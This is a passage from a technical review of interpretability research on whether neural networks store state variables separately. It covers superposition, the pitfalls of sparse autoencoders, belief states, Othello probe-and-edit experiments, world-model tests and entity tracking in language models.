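Superposition can cause two kinds of interference. In projection interference, the network reads an input of the wrong age because that input's direction overlaps with the readout. This can happen with only one input in memory. In composition interference, several inputs add up to a vector that looks like an input that never arrived.

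The networks, most of which had two hidden neurons, controlled interference in different ways. In a fully linear network, each input's vector rotated and shrank at every step, spiralling towards zero, so old inputs disturbed the output until they faded. With a ReLU on the output, any vector in the half of the plane that points away from the readout produces an output of zero on its own. Networks that also had a ReLU in the recurrence kept inputs in this half until they were due and then erased them. This worked when inputs were rare. When inputs are frequent, a waiting input can cancel the one that is due, and networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU output used the spiral again.

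As the delay grew, the networks kept fewer variables instead of keeping all of them less accurately. With five input variables and two neurons, a network kept all five at a delay of 0, three at 1, two at 2 and only one at 3 or more. Storing a variable only adds interference if the network loses it before it is needed. These arrangements come from selected networks, and Shi and colleagues report that between about 8% and 54% of the trained networks, depending on sparsity, had the geometries that the study analysed.

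The delay task lets a network forget every input after k steps, but an automaton's state may have to last indefinitely, which makes superposition harder to sustain. Suppose a linear update has to leave every variable unchanged when nothing happens. If the variables' directions span the whole space, as they do in the three-variable example, the only linear map that preserves them all is the identity, which also preserves every error. Small errors then add up until they cross a threshold. A network with spare dimensions could remove errors that point in those dimensions, but superposition leaves none free.

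A nonlinear update can avoid this by rounding. It reads each variable with a threshold, then writes a clean code for the result. In the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues, layers that round this way alternate with layers that compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments as evidence that large language models also correct errors in particular features.

Rounding can't help when two combinations share a code. If the three variables in the plane are ever all on, the network continues as if they were all off. If a variable is a flip-flop, in the terms of the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, the error disappears when the next symbol sets the variable to a definite value. If it is a counter, like the light that S flips, the network turns it on when it should turn it off, and it stays wrong after every later flip. This too is an inference from the geometry, and it suggests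 that even a rare collision could ruin a long count.

### A joint code that looks like separate features

To recover superposed variables, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah + a), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

Each entry of z is a latent, and the corresponding unit-length column of D is its direction. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to h while penalising the sum of the entries of z, so that most latents are zero on any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each latent and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

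The counter modulo 6 shows how this can go wrong. In the joint code, which has one coordinate per count, an autoencoder with six latents can dedicate one latent to each count from 0 to 5. These features would be excellent by the usual standards, because exactly one would be active at a time, the reconstruction would be perfect, and each latent would have a simple description, such as "the count is 0".

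But none of these latents can change without another changing. If a researcher switches off only "the count is 3", the hidden state no longer represents any count. If they leave it on and also switch on "the count is 5", the hidden state represents two counts at once. The latents correspond to the automaton's states, not its components, and every automaton has states, including automata that don't split into components.

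The same autoencoder can also hide real components. In the factored code, parity occupies one dimension and the remainder modulo 3 occupies a plane. An autoencoder could describe this code with five latents, two for parity and three for the remainder, with two active at a time. If the codes for parity and the remainder both have length 1, the two active values add up to 2. A latent for a whole count points diagonally between the two subspaces, so by Pythagoras' theorem it needs a value of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours six latents for the counts over five for the components, even though the components lie in perpendicular subspaces. The hexagon's six corners also lead to six latents. All three codes can give the same result, so a researcher can't use the autoencoder to determine which one the network uses.

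Twenty yes-or-no components have more than a million possible joint states, so an autoencoder with fewer latents couldn't give each state its own latent. It would have to represent components, or mixtures of a few of them. But its training doesn't use the order of the hidden vectors. The same latents would fit equally well if the vectors were shuffled, so they can't show whether the variables they describe update separately.

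Good scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could hardly move from their random starting points. These did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, such as how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active and how an edit along its direction changes the output. The survey also cites an earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that the inputs that most activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. Trained latents may still be meaningful, but claiming that one corresponds to a variable of the network requires showing that it clearly outperforms a random baseline.

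According to Shi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers the true features if the activations come from a particular kind of model. But Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, in the cases they analysed, the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. The counter's parity is even half the time, so it is far from sparse.

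### Belief states and the case for sparse features

Shai and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that belief states "invalidate" an assumption behind sparse autoencoders. The assumption is that a network with enough dimensions would give every feature its own perpendicular direction, and that features overlap only for lack of space. Elhage and colleagues describe real networks as noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones that have the same features without the interference. Shai and colleagues argue that the overlap within a factor's subspace serves to give similar codes to contexts that lead to similar predictions.

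In Mess3, the three corners of the triangle of belief states lie at 120 degrees to one another when measured from its centre, just like the directions in the example of three superposed variables. But here the directions overlap because the probabilities of the three states add up to 1. Evidence for one state therefore has to be evidence against the others, and more dimensions wouldn't change that.

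Belief states are also dense: they have a value at every token, whereas a sparse feature is usually zero. An autoencoder could cover the triangle with many small patches and assign a latent to each, or use dense latents, which are nearly always active. Researchers have found dense latents in language models. Sun and colleagues (2025) argued that these are real features, not faults of the training method, and Shai and colleagues suggest that belief states may explain some of them.

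Defenders of sparse features start from different evidence. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) argue that there is ample evidence that networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. They propose to separate these concepts with sparse coding, the older method behind sparse autoencoders, and then use behavioural tests to check whether the results match concepts that people understand.

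The objection succeeds against the claim that every feature is a single sparse direction. It doesn't show that networks have no sparse features, because the experiments had none, as all five factors affected every token. The toy model predicts that features that are always active won't be superposed, and that as many as fit will get their own dimensions. Shai and colleagues found that the factors occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, which agrees with this prediction. The conflict is about the geometry inside each factor. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that studies finding curved or multidimensional features in language models limit the idea of one direction per feature but don't show how common the exceptions are.

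The two views could be combined. Text may involve many small processes, most of them irrelevant at any given moment. A network could store each process as a belief state with several dimensions, and the subspaces of two processes could overlap if the processes are rarely relevant at the same time. An autoencoder for such a network would have to find a few active subspaces instead of a few active directions. The experiments so far don't test this possibility, because they use two to five factors that always matter.

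### Telling the cases apart

Changing the data or the network should have different effects on superposed variables, perpendicular subspaces and joint codes. The following predictions come from the geometry and are not published findings.

| Change | Perpendicular subspaces | Superposition | Joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine two values that never occurred together in training | Works | Works if few other variables are on | Fails |
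| Switch on many variables at once | Works | Fails | Fails if the combination is new |
| Train a wider network on the same data | Directions stay perpendicular | Directions move apart | Each combination keeps its own code |

Recombination is the most direct test of modularity. Suppose two hidden variables have nine values each, and the training data leave out a few of the 81 pairs. In a factored code, one can estimate each value's contribution from the pairs that did occur, then add two contributions to build the hidden state for a missing pair. If the network then processes further input correctly, it must treat the variables as separate. In a joint code, the missing pair has no code, and training never determined what the network should do with the sum. The belief patching by Ehrlich and colleagues comes close to this test, but it tested only the immediate prediction, not later updates.

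Leaving the extreme pairs out of an experiment could create the entanglement it was meant to detect, given what Dorrell and colleagues found about missing corner combinations.

In a sparse autoencoder, one can switch on two latents that were never active at the same time. If they belong to separate variables, the network should respond as it does to an input with both properties. If they are values of the same variable, such as "the count is 3" and "the count is 5", no input has both properties, and the response will make no sense. Even before any edit, one can suspect that two latents are values of the same variable if each is common in a large dataset but they never occur together.

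Widening the network can help distinguish superposition from the overlap within a belief state. Superposed directions should move towards right angles as the network gains dimensions, while the directions from the centre of a Mess3 triangle to its three corners should stay 120 degrees apart. Shai and colleagues' transformers fit the second pattern, since those with 480 dimensions still used about two for each factor.

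Researchers can also look for signs of superposition in a network's behaviour, without first finding any directions. A network that relies on superposition should make more errors when many variables are on at once, even if it handles each variable well alone. Such errors might also arise because these inputs were rare in training. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers can train a wider network on the same data. If it handles those inputs correctly, the data were sufficient and the narrower network lacked capacity.

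## What is observed in models whose factors are not known in advance

Researchers who study a network trained on a board game know the rules but not which variables the network uses to follow them. They know even less about a network trained on ordinary text. In both settings, they have found variables they can read and sometimes edit one at a time. But these variables often aren't the components into which the underlying automaton splits, and some networks perform well without tracking those components.

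### The squares of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves from random legal games. It never received a picture of the board, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

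Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares on the Othello board to tell whether it was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), nonlinear probes got 26.2% of squares wrong with an untrained network and 1.7% with the trained one. Linear probes did far worse. Later researchers found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white.

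A disc's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is. A network that stores ownership and turn in separate directions therefore has no single direction for colour, just as a network that stores the light and the XOR of light and door has no single direction for the door.

Some of the nonlinear probes' success requires no knowledge of flips. *How High Is 0.6?* compared a nonlinear probe for black and white with a baseline that gives each disc the colour it had when placed. The probe classified about 89% of squares correctly, but this closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The evidence that the network represents the board is stronger when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

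Squares whose states can be read from a model aren't necessarily independent components. Suppose Black plays next to a white disc. The white disc turns black if there is a black disc at the other end of its line, but otherwise it may stay white. Two boards can therefore have the same colour on that square before a move and different colours after the same move, so grouping boards by the colour of one square does not give a preserved partition. Squares also influence one another in both directions, so they don't form a cascade. Only occupancy updates separately, because a square fills when someone plays there and never empties again.

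Researchers can nevertheless edit the squares one at a time. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained transformers on Othello and edited the hidden state after 20 moves to change the owner of one disc. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. A score of +1 means the predictions match the edited board on the squares whose legality should change, and −1 means they still match the original board.

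Two of the methods changed the hidden vector until a probe gave the desired reading. The third used a separate network to convert a board into a hidden vector, then replaced the old vector with the new one. All three scored between +0.81 and +0.83. They also reduced the prediction error over the whole board by 62% to 72%, so any damage to other squares was limited.

Othello squares therefore meet the weakest and the strongest claims about modularity, at least for the next prediction, but not the claim in between. A researcher can read and edit one square at a time even though the squares don't update separately. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) likewise treats how a state is used and how it updates as questions that need separate evidence. Brodjian and colleagues scored only a single step, and an edit persisted through further moves when they also rewrote the history.

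A network's representation of the board may also be partly separate from its representation of the game's rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on more than one version of Othello. Probes for one version could edit the board representation in another almost as well as that version's own probes, even when the two sets of probes had only moderately similar directions.

### Simpler rules and worse edits

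Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on three simpler versions of the game. In the first, players can place a disc anywhere next to one of their own, which reduces flips from 2.2 per move to 0.27. The other two versions have no flips, with the second using the same placement rule as the first and the third using the original rule. In the table, a probe scores 1 if it makes no errors and 0 if it does no better than always guessing each square's most common state.

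| Game | Linear probe on the list of moves | Linear probe on the network | Best edit using a probe | Edit by overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

This is the opposite of what one might expect from the partition test. Without flips, each square's next state depends only on its own state and the latest move. From the point of view of the player about to move, a newly placed disc is "theirs", and every other disc switches between "mine" and "theirs". Apart from turns that a player has to skip, the board therefore splits into 64 small automata running in parallel. Yet edits failed in both games without flips and worked best in the game whose squares interact most.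 (This comparison is an inference from the rules, not a claim in the paper.)

A likely reason is that without flips, the network doesn't need to compute the board in advance. The list of moves already shows who placed each disc, and attention can look up those moves when needed. With flips, the network has to combine many moves to find a disc's current owner. It seems to do this in its middle layers, where edits worked best, and then use the result to find the legal moves.

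In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, overwriting did work, with a score of +0.86, when the researchers fitted the conversion from board to hidden vector at a single point in the game. The network may therefore have a usable code for the board, but one that changes as the game goes on.

The last game in the table shows how correlated variables can make probe results misleading. Each square can only hold one colour, so whether it is occupied determines its colour, and the network never needs to represent colour separately. Probes still predicted colour perfectly, even on an untrained network, because detecting occupancy was enough.

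Edits to independent variables can also fail outside board games. In the Rayworld environment, two discs move at constant speed across a plane, and the network receives a one-dimensional image of them at each step. The discs never collide, so they move independently. Linear probes explained 87% of the variance in the discs' positions and velocities, but edits based on probes scored only −0.10 and −0.16. Overwriting the hidden vector scored +0.59, but this replaces the codes for both discs at once, so it doesn't test whether the codes are separate.

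Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the network shifts recent images along instead of computing where the discs are. To discourage this, they trained a network on images whose viewpoint kept changing. The network had to compute its hidden state before receiving the next viewpoint, so the state had to be useful for any viewpoint. With eight-pixel images, this raised the scores for probe-based edits from +0.21 to +0.55 and from −0.07 to +0.42. Whether a variable can be edited therefore depends on both what the network has to predict and how the environment splits.

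### Good predictions without the right automaton

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked the more basic question of whether a model's predictions follow the states of the true automaton at all. Legal predictions are weak evidence that they do. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full, a model that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

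Their tests therefore use longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, and checks whether the model allows the continuations that distinguish them after one history but not the other.

One study trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The transformer trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a valid turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time. But its compression score was only 0.10 out of 1. A transformer trained on random walks scored 0.50 on compression, although it was almost perfect at distinction.

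The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if, for even one continuation, the model gives every step a probability above 1% after one history but not after the other. But the errors also affected the routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first transformer's turns with the valid turn it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

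These results concern a premise of the modularity assumption, not whether the variables are separate. The state in the taxi task consists of the current intersection and the destination, which update separately, but the tests treat the two as a single state and so can't show whether a model keeps them separate. They show that the model's predictions depend on the route taken as well as on the state. The automaton that describes the model therefore differs from the one that describes the map, and a decomposition of the map's automaton may not apply to the model.

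Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of OthelloGPT. The one trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did poorly. The successful edits to Othello boards were also made in networks trained on random games. People write text for a purpose, so its patterns may be closer to those of championship games. According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), later work also found OthelloGPT's representation fragile, especially when different boards have the same legal moves.

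Language models from 2023 and 2024 showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 correctly answered every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The eight models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

### Objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how pretrained language models keep track of objects that move. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a question about the contents of one box. Every instruction names the objects it affects and leaves the others unchanged, so the task splits into one automaton per object. Each automaton has eight states: absent, or in one of the seven boxes.

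Tang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state of CodeLlama-13B at the last word of the question. For objects mentioned in the text, probes for each object's location were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question was about were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. If the model had kept a separate record for each object, the location probes should have recovered them all. The model instead gathered the relevant information once it reached the question.

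So even the weakest claim, that each variable can be read separately, fails here for the boxes that the question isn't about, although the task splits perfectly into separate variables. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) distinguishes between looking up a state and maintaining it. The small transformers trained on several hidden processes needed an up-to-date belief about each process at every token, whereas in the box texts the model doesn't need a box's contents until the question.

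The model can look up the answer because each instruction sets an object's location to a definite value, as a symbol sets a flip-flop. The last instruction that names the object therefore determines where it is. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects explicitly reduces the model's need to update their states step by step.

No single instruction determines the state of the light or the door, because every flip matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables keep their first value. At the second, later instructions can overwrite them. At the third, a new value can depend on the old one, as it does for the light. None of the pretrained models tested, including leading commercial ones, reliably solved the third level over long sequences. If a model loses track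 of such a variable, researchers can't find an accurate record of it in the model.

### When removing one object affects another box

Tang and colleagues also found a failure of isolation. When an instruction removes an object, CodeLlama adds a signal at the object's name that makes the model less likely to name the object later. Erasing the signal there brought the object back into the answer. Probes could read the signal even more accurately at the box number, but erasing it there had no effect. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls such information inert, meaning that it can be decoded but does not affect the response.

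The relevant signal is attached to the object rather than to a particular box, so removing an object from one box should also affect the other boxes. To test this, the researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three situations missing from the usual test set. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
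| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is somewhat ambiguous, because a reader might assume that the text gave the wrong box number and that the object is gone. The second is clearer, because removing a pill from Box 0 does not affect a pill in Box 3, yet the smaller model often left out both.

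Erasing the signal restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of failures in the first two situations, depending on the model. It worked in only 24% and 50% of failures in the third, where the model also has to keep the instructions in order. These results support the explanation but suggest that the signal isn't the only cause.

### How models connect names and properties

A text can also create variables that no fixed list of features includes. For example, it might say that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. If a network has one feature for each name and one for each job, all four will be active, but they won't show who has which job. A separate direction for every possible pair would solve this, but the network would then be encoding names and jobs jointly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) therefore aim to decode whole statements, such as that Greg works as a nurse, in *Monitoring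 Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*.

Earlier studies, as summarised by Tang and colleagues, found that language models often link related items, such as a person and their job, by their order in the text. If Greg and "nurse" come first, the model attaches a signal for the first position to both, then uses it to find the job when asked about Greg. More recent work found that this signal combines at least three mechanisms, whose roles depend on the context.

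Tang and colleagues confirmed that position can be a separate variable in the box task. They transferred activations to the original text from a text with different objects in a different order. The model then named the object at the transferred position in the original text rather than an object from the other text, so the edit had changed the position without carrying over the object's identity. The same subspace held the position whether the object came from the opening description or from a later instruction to put it in a box.

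This is good evidence that a pretrained model has a variable that researchers can edit separately. The variable points to part of the text rather than storing the contents of a box, so a researcher who looked only for a direction representing "the watch is in Box 1" could miss it.

### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can behave perfectly without having well-separated parts. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website that showed users pictures drawn by small networks, then varied the networks whose pictures they chose. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Kumar and colleagues trained another network with an equivalent architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard training method.

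Kumar and colleagues then varied the weights of both networks one at a time. Varying some weights in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink while leaving a recognisable skull. Varying those in the trained network only distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores the two sides of the skull separately instead of using their symmetry, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

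This experiment tests whether the computation is modular, not whether the hidden state has separate directions. Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights in random combinations, and the difference between the networks remained, so it wasn't just a result of examining the weights one at a time.

The experiment is weaker evidence about language models. Each network drew only one picture, so training did not require the trained network to learn how a mouth can vary independently of an eye. A language model, by contrast, encounters the same variable in many combinations. Picbreeder's users also chose among variations over many generations, which may have favoured networks that vary in sensible ways.

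A result from the box task suggests that a pretrained model can have a milder form of this problem. In the early stages of connecting an object with its box, CodeLlama used largely different attention heads depending on whether the object came from the opening description or a later instruction. It thus partly duplicated the mechanism, although it used a shared code for position.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from the language model GPT-3. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. This could be because GPT-3 has separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of things, or because a single mechanism receives less reliable numbers when the text is about animals. Kumar and colleagues note that such errors may disappear in larger models even if the representation remains fractured,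 so better answers from newer models wouldn't show whether they use separate mechanisms or a single one.

### When researchers choose the variables

In most of these tests, a researcher chooses the variables first, and a different choice can change the result. In Rayworld with five-pixel images, edits based on probes for the discs' positions and velocities scored +0.14 and −0.10. When Brodjian and colleagues instead described each disc by its width and location in the image, edits to the same network scored +0.51 and +0.60, though it may have helped that the new description had far fewer possible values. The earlier failure therefore didn't show that the network had no editable variables for the discs.

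*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles organises information by the rows, columns and boxes to which the rules apply, rather than by individual cell. A researcher who tested only individual cells could miss this structure. OthelloGPT also has variables other than the state of each square. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes can identify which discs the latest move flips.

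None of these studies searched a pretrained model for separate belief states about several hidden processes. Ehrlich and colleagues, who edited such belief states in small transformers, describe their work as groundwork for studying pretrained models. With ordinary text, a researcher would first have to guess the processes. A failed edit could then mean either that the model had no separate belief state or that the guess was wrong.
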